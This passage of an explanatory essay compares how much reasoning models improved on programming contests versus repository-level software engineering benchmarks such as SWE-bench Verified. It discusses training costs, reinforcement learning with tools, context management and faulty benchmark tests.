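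o1 resolved 48.9% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, according to the comparison table in *DeepSeek-R1*. Subtracting the gains that OpenAI reported for o1-preview and o1 puts GPT-4o at about 32%, so o1 had about double the odds of resolving a task (a gain of 0.7 in log-odds). Doubling the odds on the contest problem would have raised the chance of solving it from 6% to only about 11%.

This makes the contrast look larger than it was. OpenAI allowed ten submissions per contest problem, and extra attempts widen the gap between a weak solver and a strong one. If the ten were independent, a 6% chance of success with ten submissions corresponds to about 0.6% with one, and 90% to about 20%. The gain for single attempts would then be 3.8 instead of 5.0. OpenAI also calculated the ratings from placings against human contestants, so treating them as chances of solving a problem is a further approximation.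 The five tries per task on SWE-bench matter less. Even if the scores were pass@5, the single-attempt gain would be about 0.6.

A bigger problem is that a resolution rate averages over tasks of very different difficulty, which can hide large gains on some of them. For example, GPT-4o and o1 might both always solve 30 out of 100 tasks and never solve another 50. If o1's odds on the remaining 20 were 145 times GPT-4o's, the chance of success on each could rise from 10% to 94%. The total would then rise from 32 to 49, as it did on SWE-bench Verified. Faulty tests make this worse, because a task whose tests reject correct patches stays unsolved however good the model is. But faulty tests alone explain little, because even if they made a third of the tasks impossible, the gain on the rest would be only about 1.1 in log-odds.

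Comparing one average with another is fairer. Guo and colleagues give single-attempt scores for the same models on LiveCodeBench, an older and easier benchmark than LiveCodeBench Pro, with contest problems mainly from the sites LeetCode and AtCoder. They also give figures for DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, which share a base model.

| Benchmark | GPT-4o → o1 | Gain in log-odds | DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | Gain in log-odds |
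|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codeforces rating | 808 → 1673 | 5.0 | 1134 → 2029 | 5.2 |
| LiveCodeBench | 32.9% → 63.4% | 1.3 | 36.2% → 65.9% | 1.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | about 32% → 48.9% | 0.7 | 42.0% → 49.2% | 0.3 |

For DeepSeek's pair, which the company ran in the same scaffold, the contest gain was about four times the engineering gain. For OpenAI's pair, the ratio depends on which GPT-4o score is used as the baseline. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agents and scaffolds, lists GPT-4o scores on SWE-bench Verified from 23.2% to 38.8%, depending on the scaffold, which would put o1's gain between 0.4 and 1.2. The premise still holds, since the contest gain was larger in every version of the comparison, but a factor of two to four is much easier to defend than the factor of seven implied by the ratings.

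### Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1

In late 2024, a model without long reasoning did about as well as o1 on SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering benchmark. The October version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a Codeforces rating of 717 in DeepSeek's table, below GPT-4o's 759, and solved 38.9% of LiveCodeBench. Yet it resolved 50.8% of SWE-bench Verified, against 48.9% for o1 and 49.2% for R1. Its lead over o1 was about ten of the 500 tasks, which is small enough to count as a tie.

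Claude's score had risen quickly. The June version of the same model scored 33.6% in the SWE-agent scaffold, according to leaderboard data in *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (2026). The rise to 50.8% is a gain of 0.7 in log-odds, as large as the step from GPT-4o to o1, though neither Claude version was a reasoning model. The model and the scaffold both changed, so the two scores can't show how much each contributed.

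The tie means a model could match o1 on these tasks without long reasoning. Reasoning may still have contributed to o1's score, since OpenAI and Anthropic trained on different data and published little about it. And o1 was well ahead, by 61.7% to 45.3%, on Aider's polyglot benchmark, a code-editing test that DeepSeek also counts as engineering.

R1 is cleaner evidence because one team built both R1 and V3 and tested them in the same way. R1 gained 895 rating points over V3 but only 7.2 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and 3.7 on Aider. Its developers blamed slow evaluation for the small gains in software engineering and expected the next version to do better. They proposed rejection sampling, in which the model writes many patches and then learns to imitate those that pass, and running the tests in the background while training continued.

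Results from agents in 2025 look similar. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) ran many models in SWE-agent on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which does not reason at length, resolved 44%, and the company's reasoning model o4-mini resolved 50% at high effort, a difference of three tasks. On a set of hard contest problems discussed below, the same two models scored 10.5% and 35.5%. An equal gain in log-odds on the SWE-bench tasks would have put o4-mini at about 79%, a difference large enough to detect with only 50 tasks.

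In the same test, DeepSeek-V3 resolved 24% and R1 resolved none. This is weak evidence about the value of reasoning, because an agent has to use tools and produce output in a required format at every step. R1's developers had acknowledged that it could not use tools and was poor at formatting its output as required.

### Which kinds of task gain from thinking

Evidence from outside programming also suggests that a chain of thought helps mainly with certain kinds of problem. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, searched 4,642 papers from three conferences and found 110 that compared a chain of thought with a direct answer, in 1,218 comparisons. A chain of thought raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic reasoning, such as sorting words or finding the shortest path through a network, by 12.3 on mathematics and by 6.9 on logic. On other tasks, the average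 score rose from 56.1 to 56.8.

The researchers then ran 14 models on 20 datasets and found the same pattern. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many school and university subjects, as much as 95% of the improvement came from items with an equals sign in the question or the answer. Questions about common sense and reading comprehension gained almost nothing, even though answering them takes some reasoning.

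To find out why, Sprague and colleagues separated planning from execution. A model first translated a word problem into a short Python program, which served as the plan. It then either gave the program's result immediately, worked through the program step by step in text, or passed it to a Python interpreter. Having a plan accounted for little of the gain. Working through the steps in text helped a lot, and using the interpreter usually helped more. They concluded that a chain of thought is a poor but universal substitute for a program that does the calculation exactly.

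A programming agent already has an interpreter, so it can run a function instead of tracing it in text. If chains of thought mostly help with tracing, an agent should benefit less from them than a model that must solve contest problems without running code. The weakness of this argument is that Sprague and colleagues studied prompted chains of thought in models from before o1, not models that had learned to check and revise their work through reinforcement learning. They also left long-range planning almost entirely out of their experiments.

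More recent work covers models trained to reason, though only small ones. Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, compared thinking and ordinary versions of open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters on six benchmarks, none of them about code. They used GPT-4o to label 15,282 chains of thought for behaviours such as planning and for failures such as an invalid inference. They measured how often a model reached the right answer despite at least one failure. On 500 mathematics problems, thinking models did so 40.8% of the time and ordinary models 17.8%. On logic puzzles that reward recognizing a pattern quickly, ordinary models did so more often, at 24.5% compared with 11.1% for thinking models.

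This gives some support to both sides. Again, thinking helped most on tasks that rewarded long calculation. But work on a codebase requires recovering from mistakes, and thinking models also did this more often on a benchmark heavy in factual knowledge (16.8% versus 6.3%). Self-correction, testing hypotheses and admitting uncertainty were much more common in thinking models. Confidence that matched the strength of the reasoning was no more common in them, although it was far more closely associated with correct answers. That association is uncertain, because the labelling model had access to the correct answer when it judged whether the confidence was justified.

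Part of the pattern may be due to something other than computation before the answer. In *Post-Reasoning*, Sin, Bhardwaj and Poria (2026) told models to state an answer immediately and justify it afterwards. Scores on competition mathematics rose by an average of about 25% relative to a low starting point, while scores on school arithmetic rose by about 1%. Asking for a justification seems to help on the same kinds of problem as thinking before answering, though much less.

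### Why the gains might concentrate there

The best-supported explanation is the cost of checking answers during training. R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million answers. If each had taken two seconds to check, as a contest program might, the checking would have used about four months of machine time. At five minutes each, which is plausible for installing a large project and running its tests, it would have taken about 50 years. A company can spread that work over many machines, but it still pays 150 times as much to check each answer. Developers with a fixed budget therefore had good reason to train on contest problems and mathematics.

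The intermediate versions of R1 show how much the choice of training data matters. When one stage added a large body of general text and engineering examples for the model to imitate, its Aider score rose from 25.6% to 44.8%, while its Codeforces rating rose by only 59 points. However, the previous stage, reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, had already raised Aider from 6.7% to 25.6% and SWE-bench Verified from 39.6% to 44.6%. Some of that earlier gain may have carried over from puzzles and some may have come from the bug fixes in the training set, but Guo and colleagues did not separate the two.

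If cost is the main reason the gains were concentrated in contest problems, that concentration was temporary, because repositories also have tests and companies can buy more machines. Later scores suggest that it was. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* lists OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 82.6% on SWE-bench Verified in a minimal scaffold, a gain of 1.6 in log-odds over o1. That gain is hard to reconcile with the idea that reasoning models cannot improve much outside puzzles, although how much of it is real engineering progress is a separate dispute.

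Another explanation is that a contest statement gives the model every fact the solution depends on at the start, so more thinking can always, in principle, get closer to the answer. In the Auckland example, a model could think about the bug report for a million tokens without discovering the extra day in the reminders module. This fits Sprague and colleagues' results on factual questions, where thinking barely helped when the model lacked the knowledge it needed. An agent can open the file, however, and thinking may help it decide which file to open. In that case, the value of reasoning depends on how well the agent can search.

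Contest problems also tend to have short answers that take a long search to find. The program for the zero-sum problem has about fifteen lines, but finding it may mean trying and discarding several approaches, all of which fits in a chain of thought. This is the weakest of the explanations, because the average human fix in SWE-bench is also short, at 33 lines. The search is different, though, since a programmer looks for a bug mostly by opening files and running code. Reasoning models also gained a great deal on Olympiad and university contests, which leave more room for long programs than a typical Codeforces round.

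Finally, contestants can test their programs on the sample cases in the problem statement. Discarding programs that failed those samples raised o1-ioi's Codeforces rating by 285 points, which multiplies its odds of solving any given problem by about five, without any change to the model. Better checking would have helped even more at the 2024 Olympiad, where o1-ioi scored 213 points with 50 submissions per problem and 362 with 10,000. Bug reports, however, rarely come with tests, so a model that writes ten patches may have no way to tell which one is right.

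But this can explain only part of the gain. The LiveCodeBench scores are for single attempts with no selection, and they still roughly doubled. OpenAI's models also improved on HackerRank Astra, which supplies no public test cases. Most serious projects have tests that an agent can run. The agent can also write a script that reproduces the reported bug, much as o3 learned to check its contest programs against slower ones that were more likely to be correct.

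### New ability or greater reliability

A related dispute is over whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve problems that were previously beyond it or makes it reliable at problems it already solved occasionally. In the second case, gains would appear mainly on problems that the model could sometimes solve before this training and whose solutions can be checked automatically.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem, before and after reinforcement learning. Suppose a model solves each of 100 problems 5% of the time before reinforcement learning. Its pass@1 is 5%, but with 256 attempts it will almost certainly solve them all. After training, it solves 60 of the problems 90% of the time and never solves the other 40. Its pass@1 rises to 54%, while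 its pass@256 falls from 100% to 60%. The trained model is far more useful to someone who asks once, but it can solve fewer problems.

The researchers found this kind of crossover on mathematics, code and problems with images. The trained models were ahead with one attempt, but the untrained ones overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter model given 128 attempts solved about nine percentage points more before training than after it. During one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell. Six training algorithms gave much the same result.

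For code, the researchers tested a 7-billion-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning on 12,000 contest-style problems. Code is a good test of the claim because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck, whereas a model can guess the answer to a mathematics problem. To guard against such guesses, the researchers read the chains of thought behind correct answers to some of the hardest mathematics problems. For most of those problems, the base model had produced at least one sound solution.

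In the code experiments, though, neither starting model was a raw base model. One had already learned to follow instructions, and the other, a 14-billion-parameter model, had learned to imitate R1. The comparison therefore shows only what one more round of reinforcement learning added, on models much smaller than o1 or R1. Yue and colleagues also left open whether much longer training would change the result.

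Later papers argue that reinforcement learning does widen the range of problems a model solves. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) argues that early training favours answers that are already likely, which can narrow this range, but that prolonged training encourages exploration and eventually widens it. One possible reason is that GRPO provides no training signal on problems the model always solves, so as the number of such problems grows, training concentrates on those it solves only sometimes.

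Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, worked on the opposite case, problems a model never solves. They gave each model 256 attempts at every training problem to find those at or just beyond its limit. A stronger model then wrote worked solutions to 20 of them, which the student model learned to imitate before ordinary reinforcement learning. After three rounds of this, average pass@256 on mathematics was 9.8 points higher than before training. Reinforcement learning without the worked solutions lowered it by 0.5 points.

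Cai and colleagues offer a way past the limit, but their results also confirm much of the original finding. Ordinary reinforcement learning did not widen the range of solvable problems in their experiments either. The new ability came with help from a stronger model, and Yue and colleagues had already found that imitating a stronger model adds ability. The strongest evidence against a fixed limit would be new ability gained from longer training without a stronger model's help, on large models and in programming instead of mathematics.

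The dispute matters less for software engineering than it might seem. GPT-4o could already resolve about a third of SWE-bench Verified, so reinforcement learning had plenty of occasional successes to make reliable. The effort of checking whether an attempt had succeeded was the main limit on training in 2024. A programmer who asks for one patch benefits just as much from reliability as from new ability. Yue and colleagues themselves suggested that training in which a model acts repeatedly and sees the results might produce abilities that training on single answers does not.

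### Uneven gains within contests

Even among contest problems, early reasoning models improved much more on some than on others. OpenAI published o3's result on each of the 102 Codeforces problems behind its rating of 2724. By the difficulty bands that Zheng and colleagues use in LiveCodeBench Pro, o3 solved 40 of the 43 easy problems, 30 of the 37 medium ones and only 3 of the 22 hard ones. It had more than a thousand programs and ten submissions per problem, so bad luck on a single attempt doesn't fully explain its failures on the hard ones.

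In *AetherCode*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found the same decline on problems from other contests. They collected 456 problems from national and international Olympiads and from university contests held between January 2024 and May 2025. Sixty-seven experienced contestants added test cases until the tests accepted every known correct solution and rejected every known wrong one, more than 30,000 solutions in all. Each model attempted each problem four times, and the scores give the average success rate of a single attempt.

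| Difficulty | GPT-4o | o4-mini (high effort) |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 11.6% | 65.3% |
| Medium | 1.0% | 32.1% |
| Hard | 0.2% | 8.0% |
| Extreme | 0% | 3.8% |

The gain from GPT-4o to o4-mini falls from 54 percentage points on easy problems to 8 on hard ones. In log-odds, the gain is smaller on easy problems (2.7) than on medium and hard ones (about 3.8). GPT-4o's score on hard problems amounts to one correct answer in 528 attempts, so the log-odds figure for those problems is very rough. Still, it suggests that o4-mini improved at every difficulty level and scored low on hard problems mostly because GPT-4o started so far from solving them. On repository tasks, too, a small percentage-point gain can easily be mistaken for a small improvement when the change in odds is large.

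Results also varied by topic. o4-mini solved 38.1% of problems on basic algorithms but 7.3% of those on trees, a branching data structure. The second figure is based on only 24 problems and seven correct answers. No ordinary model in the comparison came close to o4-mini overall. GPT-4.1 solved 15.3% of the problems when given four attempts at each, less than half of the 35.5% that o4-mini solved with one attempt.

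Wang and colleagues' conclusion that models still trailed the best human contestants by a wide margin was soon out of date. Their collection includes the 2024 ICPC world finals, and OpenAI's system solved every problem at the 2025 finals. By the end of August 2026, AI systems had also outscored every human at the AtCoder finals and on that year's Olympiad problems.

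## The view that training with tools matters more than longer thinking

Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched o1 on SWE-bench Verified without long reasoning, so its skill must have come from something else. Some developers of coding agents credit practice: a model becomes good at repository work when its developers train it to search, edit and run real code, and when its scaffold gives it decent tools. On this view, thinking still helps, but mostly in short pieces between actions, after the model has seen something new. This is called interleaved thinking. *Aligning to What?*, by the Chinese company MiniMax, argues that one round of thought at the start of a long task is not enough, because using tools repeatedly returns unexpected results that the model has to interpret.

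### One trajectory, step by step

Suppose an agent is fixing the Auckland bug, in which a spreadsheet export shows 2 March instead of 3 March. It first searches for "export", which might appear in sixty files. Thinking can help narrow the search. A date that is a day early for customers far to the east suggests a time-zone fault, so the agent can also search for "UTC". But it can't deduce the helper function's name or which file contains it, however long it thinks.

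The agent then reads the export code and follows its call to the helper. It can now reason as it would on a contest problem. 9 a.m. on 3 March in Auckland is 8 p.m. on 2 March in UTC. The helper drops the time of day before converting, so only 2 March is left.

To reproduce the bug, the agent writes a script that creates such an invoice and exports it. The agent can design the script by reasoning alone, but it can confirm the diagnosis only by running the script and checking the printed date.

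Next, the agent edits the helper and the export. At this step, it asks whether anything else in the project calls the helper. This question is the most valuable thought in the trajectory. It takes about ten words, and the agent answers it with another search.

If the agent doesn't think of that, it can still find out by running the tests. The test for payment reminders fails because the date is 4 March instead of 3 March. The agent opens the reminders module, finds that the module's author added an extra day for New Zealand, and has to work out whether the extra day is safe to delete.

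Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) gives examples of a real model dividing its thinking in much the same way. Together AI, a cloud company, and its partners trained the model, also called DeepSWE, by reinforcement learning on repository tasks. It often used about 2,000 tokens per step when locating a bug or working out a fix, but only 100 to 200 when moving through a file or searching for a term. Its developers had not programmed this split. During training, the average response became shorter while the number of steps grew.

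### Learning from patches without running them

Reinforcement learning on repositories follows the same loop as on contest problems, but the scoring is much harder to set up. Each task needs an environment, which is an isolated copy of the project as it was before the fix, with the required software installed and the tests ready to run.

Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025) avoided this expense in *SWE-RL* by running no code during training. The team, mostly at Meta, gave the company's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 an issue and the full text of the files to change, mixed with some related files that needed no change. The model wrote a chain of thought and then its edits, which a program compared with the patch the project had accepted.

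An answer in the wrong format earned −1. Any other answer earned between 0 and 1, depending on how similar its text was to the human patch. A standard Python tool calculated this similarity as twice the number of matching characters divided by the combined length of the two texts. If the human patch has 500 characters and the model's has 400, of which 300 match, the reward is 600/900, or about 0.67. The researchers used GRPO for 1,600 steps, with 32 problems and 16 answers per problem. They also tried rewarding only exact matches, but the average reward stayed near zero and the model improved less.

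Similarity is a crude measure of correctness. In the Auckland case, a patch that fixes the helper and the export but leaves the reminders wrong would share most of its text with the full fix and receive a high reward. A correct fix written in a different style could receive very little, as Wei and colleagues acknowledge.

The method still worked fairly well. The trained model resolved 41.0% of SWE-bench Verified, although it needed 500 candidate patches per task and a selection procedure that ran tests the model had written. With 20 candidates, it resolved 33.6%. In a simpler comparison, each model got the right files and a single attempt. The original Llama resolved 5.4%, a copy trained by imitation 29.6% and the reinforcement-learning version 34.8%. The original put only 12.2% of its answers in the right format, so much of its deficit came from formatting rather than from a failure to understand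 bugs. The two trained versions were about equally good at formatting, so the five-point gap between them is more informative.

The model also improved on tasks outside its training. Its score for inferring a program's input from its output rose from 60.5% to 71.6%, and its score on competition mathematics rose from 70.9% to 73.7% when the researchers ignored formatting. If practice on bug reports improves performance in mathematics, it is harder to argue that puzzles and engineering draw on separate abilities.

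SWE-RL only partly supports the case for training with tools. Its model learned from repository material but never searched a codebase or ran a command during training. Its developers named learning from interaction as the next step.

### Rewarding a whole trajectory

In *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, a model without long reasoning. They began with 21,336 tasks from about 3,400 Python projects and kept 7,249, removing those with unclear descriptions, those that required an agent to guess function names, and those whose tests gave inconsistent results over 50 runs.

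The agent can't see the whole state of the project, only the issue and the output of its own commands. It gets no reward until it submits a patch, which earns 1 if it passes the tests and 0 if it doesn't. Long attempts also lose points. For an attempt of n steps, with a threshold of L and a maximum of T, the adjustment once n reaches L is

(L − n) / (T − L)

With L = 40 and T = 80, for example, a successful attempt of 60 steps earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

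The hardest part is credit assignment, deciding which steps led to a success or failure. The researchers used a variant of GRPO with ten attempts per task. If two of the ten pass and none is too long, each success gets an advantage of +2 and each failure −0.5, and the algorithm applies that number to every token the model wrote in the attempt. Suppose a successful attempt spent 15 of its 50 steps editing the wrong file and undoing the edits. Training reinforces those 15 steps as strongly as the one that found the bug. A failed attempt may contain 49 sensible steps and one bad edit, and training discourages all 50. Over many attempts, the effects of irrelevant steps should roughly cancel out, but each attempt in a repository takes a lot of compute.

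Together AI ran into both problems with DeepSWE. Each round of training needed 512 attempts in parallel, each in its own container, and the load at one point crashed the software that managed the containers. To save time, the team allowed five minutes for tests instead of SWE-bench's usual 30. It also found that an agent might fix a bug within ten steps without realizing it and go on to change unrelated files. Rewarding such an attempt reinforces the pointless edits too. The team therefore ignored in training any attempt that ran out of time, steps or context, even if its code would have passed. This prevented or delayed a collapse in the model's performance during training.

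Training with tools produced large gains on SWE-bench Verified. Golubev and colleagues first had Qwen2.5 imitate 6,548 of its own successful trajectories, which raised its score from 11.4% to 20.5%. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 39.0%. DeepSWE, which started from the reasoning model Qwen3-32B, went from 23% to 42%. In log-odds, the two models gained 1.6 and 0.9 overall, compared with 0.3 for DeepSeek-R1 over DeepSeek-V3 on the same benchmark. These figures somewhat overstate the benefit of training with tools, because both models started with low scores. Qwen2.5 had failed mainly because it wrote badly formatted commands, which is easy to correct.

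But formatting probably doesn't explain all of the improvement. Golubev and colleagues designed an imitation stage to fix their model's formatting, and the model gained another 18.5 points after that stage. It also improved on two sets of tasks held out of training, from 14.5% to 35.0% on one and from 14.6% to 31.7% on the other. Its pass@10 on SWE-bench Verified rose from 31.0% to 58.4%. This is some evidence for Yue and colleagues' suggestion that training with repeated interaction might produce new abilities, although ten attempts are too few to rule out the kind of crossover they found with single answers.

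### Cognition's SWE-2

By 2026, companies were applying this kind of training to models that had already had a lot of it. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) describes a model made by further reinforcement learning on Moonshot's Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and was already extensively trained as a coding agent. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, trained all of SWE-2's effort levels in one run, whereas Moonshot had merged separate versions to make K3.

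Cognition's reward for an attempt at effort level e is

R = S − λ_e C

where S is 1 for success and 0 for failure, C is the cost of the attempt, and λ_e is the penalty per unit of cost at that level. The company matched each λ_e to the slope of K3's own curve of performance against cost. Suppose an extra dollar at medium effort raises K3's chance of success by ten percentage points. With a penalty of 0.1 per dollar, spending that dollar neither raises nor lowers the average reward. The model can then increase its reward only by getting more out of the same money, which should improve it at every effort level without pushing the levels together.

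Cognition reports gains of "5–6 points on many benchmarks". On the four it published, SWE-2 scored between 4.5 and 5.8 points higher than K3. On Cognition's own FrontierCode 1.1 Main, the score rose from 44.2% to 50.0%. Because K3 had already had so much practice, these gains suggest that the method can still produce improvements, but they don't show that it can replace a stronger starting model. On Terminal-Bench 4, which was much harder for these models, SWE-2 rose from 21.5% to 27.3%, less than half of the 57.9% that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored.

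SWE-2 also starts making substantive edits sooner than SWE-1.7, Cognition's previous model. On FrontierCode, the median run of SWE-1.7 took 48 steps to reach one, while SWE-2 at medium effort took 18 and scored higher. Cognition says the new model is better at judging which code matters. However, its base model has almost three times as many parameters, so the extra training may not explain all of the improvement.

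Training with tools can itself lead to longer thinking. *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* (Baronio, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier Cognition model that shares a base with its predecessor but had about a hundred times as much computation for reinforcement learning. It scored 11% higher on SWE-Bench Pro and learned to think harder and take more turns on difficult problems. It also tended to overthink and check excessively, which annoyed the company's own staff. DeepSWE, by contrast, came to think less per step. The effect of training in repositories on the length of thought depends on how developers set up the training, so tool training and longer thinking are not cleanly separate causes.

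### High scores without long thinking

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 as a single model that could either answer directly or think at length first. In *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*, Anthropic explained that it had "optimized somewhat less" for mathematics and programming contests and had shifted its focus towards real business tasks. According to Towards AI, the model scored 62.3% on SWE-bench Verified without extended thinking, compared with 48.9% for o1 and 49.3% for OpenAI's o3-mini at high effort. *Budget for Reasoning to the Token* reports that Claude reached 70.3% with a more elaborate scaffold and on a subset of the tasks, again without extended thinking.

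Later in 2025, two Chinese models without long thinking came close to the best reasoning models on SWE-bench Verified. *SWE-AGILE* (Lian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists scores with the OpenHands scaffold of 71.8% for GPT-5, 69.6% for Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder and 65.4% for Moonshot's Kimi K2. Qwen3-Coder solved only 11 fewer of the 500 tasks than GPT-5, so a high score on these tasks did not require long thinking.

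Longer thinking may still have added something. Kimi K2 Thinking, Moonshot's next version of K2, reasons at length between tool calls and scored 71.3%, according to TestingCatalog. That is about six points more than K2, or 0.3 in log-odds, but Moonshot had also trained the newer model further, and the scaffolds may have differed.

Anthropic tested short thoughts more directly by giving Claude 3.7 Sonnet a "think" tool, which lets the model stop in the middle of a task and write down a thought. The tool fetches no information and changes no files. On SWE-bench, Anthropic compared 30 runs with the tool to 144 without it and found a small but statistically significant average improvement of 1.6% (p < 0.001). If that means percentage points on the full 500 tasks, the model solved eight more tasks on average with the tool.

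The same tool mattered more in a simulation of airline customer service, where an agent must apply complicated rules to each request. The success rate rose from 37% to 57% with the tool and instructions that included examples of how to reason about the rules. Much of the gain came from the examples, since the tool without them did only about as well as extended thinking and clearly worse than the tool with them. Anthropic has since improved extended thinking and now recommends it over the separate tool in most cases.

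### What these models may owe to reasoning

The best objection to these results is that reasoning may have contributed to all three models' high scores. Claude's 62.3% came from a setup that included the "think" tool. Anthropic had also used reinforcement learning to teach the same model to think at length, and switching that mode off does not undo the training. Qwen3-Coder and Kimi K2 appeared after the first reasoning models, whose outputs could have reached them through web text or through examples that their developers generated. To keep such material out of MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft AI (2026) used no text generated by language models in the first stage of training and tried to filter AI-written text out of its web data. But MAI-Thinking-1 reasons at length, so its results can't show how well a model would do without either training in reasoning or exposure to reasoning models' outputs.

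Golubev and colleagues' experiment is the best answer to this objection. They built their agent on Qwen2.5, which Alibaba released in September 2024, the same month that OpenAI released o1-preview. The agent then trained only on its own attempts, so it is unlikely to have learned much from reasoning models. It scored 39.0%, below o1's 48.9% and far below Claude's 62.3%. This shows that tool training works without learning from reasoning models, but not that it can reach the top scores that way.

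All of these agents write short thoughts. An agent that writes 150 tokens before each of 50 commands produces 7,500 tokens of thinking on one task, as much as many chains of thought for a contest problem. These agents spread their thinking out more than they avoid it. When Lian and colleagues switched off thinking in Qwen3-8B, a small model, it resolved almost no tasks. (They give the rate as 0.03%, which is impossible with two runs of 500 tasks. They may have meant 3%.) Together AI tried reinforcement learning on Qwen3-32B with thinking switched off and saw little improvement. The company suspected that the model was too small, because Claude 4 scored about the same with and without thinking.

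Moonshot's Kimi-Dev challenges this view in a different way. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained the model first on the fixed stages of Agentless, with a lot of reasoning and no open-ended loop. They argue that this taught it to locate faults, edit code and reflect on its work, and that these skills then helped it learn efficiently to act as an agent. Lian and colleagues list it at 48.6% in SWE-agent, ahead of the 39.0% that Golubev and colleagues reached from a Qwen2.5 model of the same size. The comparison is not a fair one, because the two teams' data and budgets differed, but it does weaken the claim that a model must learn repository skills by acting. Both models practised on real code, as in SWE-RL.

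Imitation further complicates the comparison between tool training and longer thinking. Together AI's *CoderForge-Preview* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on agent trajectories that had passed tests, and the resulting model reached 59.4% on SWE-bench Verified. DeepSWE, trained from the same base with reinforcement learning alone, reached 42.2%. Good examples of tool use can evidently teach a model a great deal, but they usually also contain the reasoning of the model that wrote them.

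### Thoughts and code in the same context window

A model's context window is the amount of text it can take in at once. A contest problem statement takes up very little of it, but when a model works in a repository, its reasoning must fit alongside source files, error messages and test logs. Models also tend to overlook relevant details in the middle of a long text, so irrelevant material can hurt performance well before the window is full.

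Scaffolds can reduce the clutter. In *SWE-Edit*, Zhang, Pei and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 two assistants, both running on a smaller model. One read a file and returned only the relevant parts, about 40% of the text on average. The other made the edits GPT-5 described in plain English. GPT-5's resolution rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 69.9% to 72.0%, and the cost fell by 17.9%. The two-point gain is small compared with the roughly 25 points between GPT-4's best and worst scaffolds. Better-trained models may need less help, but Zhang and colleagues changed only the viewing and editing tools.

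A model can also think more and read less. In an experiment from *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), Kimi K3.1 Pro wrote 26% more at high effort but made 54 tool calls per run instead of 89 on one group of tasks, though five other models improved overall.

An agent's designers therefore have to decide whether to keep old thoughts. Keeping them uses up space in the context window, while dropping them can force the model to work out the same things again at every step. Lian and colleagues tested both options on Qwen3-8B with a window of 65,536 tokens. The model resolved 12.42% of SWE-bench Verified when it kept all its thoughts and 15.83% when it kept only the current one. When it kept only the current thought, it wrote about 1,075 tokens of thinking per step. Runs that kept every thought averaged 26 steps, so at that rate their thoughts would fill more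 than two-fifths of the window.

Their own method, SWE-AGILE, is a compromise. At each step, the model writes a detailed thought, then a one-line digest of it, then a command. The full thoughts from the last two to five steps stay in the context, and digests replace the older ones. To teach the model this format, the researchers had a much larger Qwen3 model write the missing thoughts for 2,200 existing trajectories, showing it the command that followed each thought. They then used reinforcement learning on 896 tasks. Successful attempts earned a bonus for saving context, which encouraged short digests. The final digests were about 27 tokens each.

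The trained model resolved 24.05%, compared with 16.03% for ordinary imitation and reinforcement learning without the digests, so training alone doesn't account for the gain. But the ordinary version also lacked the thoughts that the larger model had written, so some of the eight-point difference may come from better examples of reasoning rather than better use of the context.

By contrast, the larger models of 2025 and 2026 mostly kept earlier thoughts in the context. MiniMax (2025) reported that its M2 model scored 69.4% on SWE-bench Verified with those thoughts and 67.2% without them. The difference was much greater on other agent tasks, at 23 points on simulated customer service and 12.6 points on a test of web research. One plausible reason is that a repository stores much of a coding agent's progress. The edits and test scripts remain after the thoughts behind them are removed, whereas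 a customer-service agent may have no other record of its plan.

Each model may have done best in the conditions it was trained for, which would explain why these results look contradictory. MiniMax designed M2 to carry its reasoning forward, so dropping that reasoning created conditions unlike those it was trained for. Lian and colleagues suspect that Qwen3's original training partly explains why it did worse when it kept its reasoning. The small model also had limited context space.

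Moonshot AI's models show how practice has changed. Kimi K2.5 did not support keeping thoughts across turns, K2.6 made it optional, and K2.7-code and K3 always do it. The earlier K2 Thinking could stay on course for 200 to 300 tool calls, according to NVIDIA (2025), which distributes the model. At 1,000 tokens of thought per call, 200 calls would produce 200,000 tokens. That is about three times the context window in the SWE-AGILE experiment but a fifth of the million-token window that Moonshot AI lists for K3 in *Kimi K3*.

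## Whether rising benchmark scores show real engineering progress

SWE-bench scores have risen steeply, and the view that reasoning gains carry over to engineering relies heavily on that rise. But scores can also go up because the training data included the fix, a bad patch passed weak tests, or someone built a better scaffold.

### Tests that reject correct fixes

By February 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the top score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures came from the models or the benchmark, OpenAI had at least six experienced engineers review each of the 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. Another team rechecked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks, or about 82 tasks, which is 16% of the whole benchmark. The true number may be higher because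 OpenAI did not audit the tasks that o3 solved reliably.

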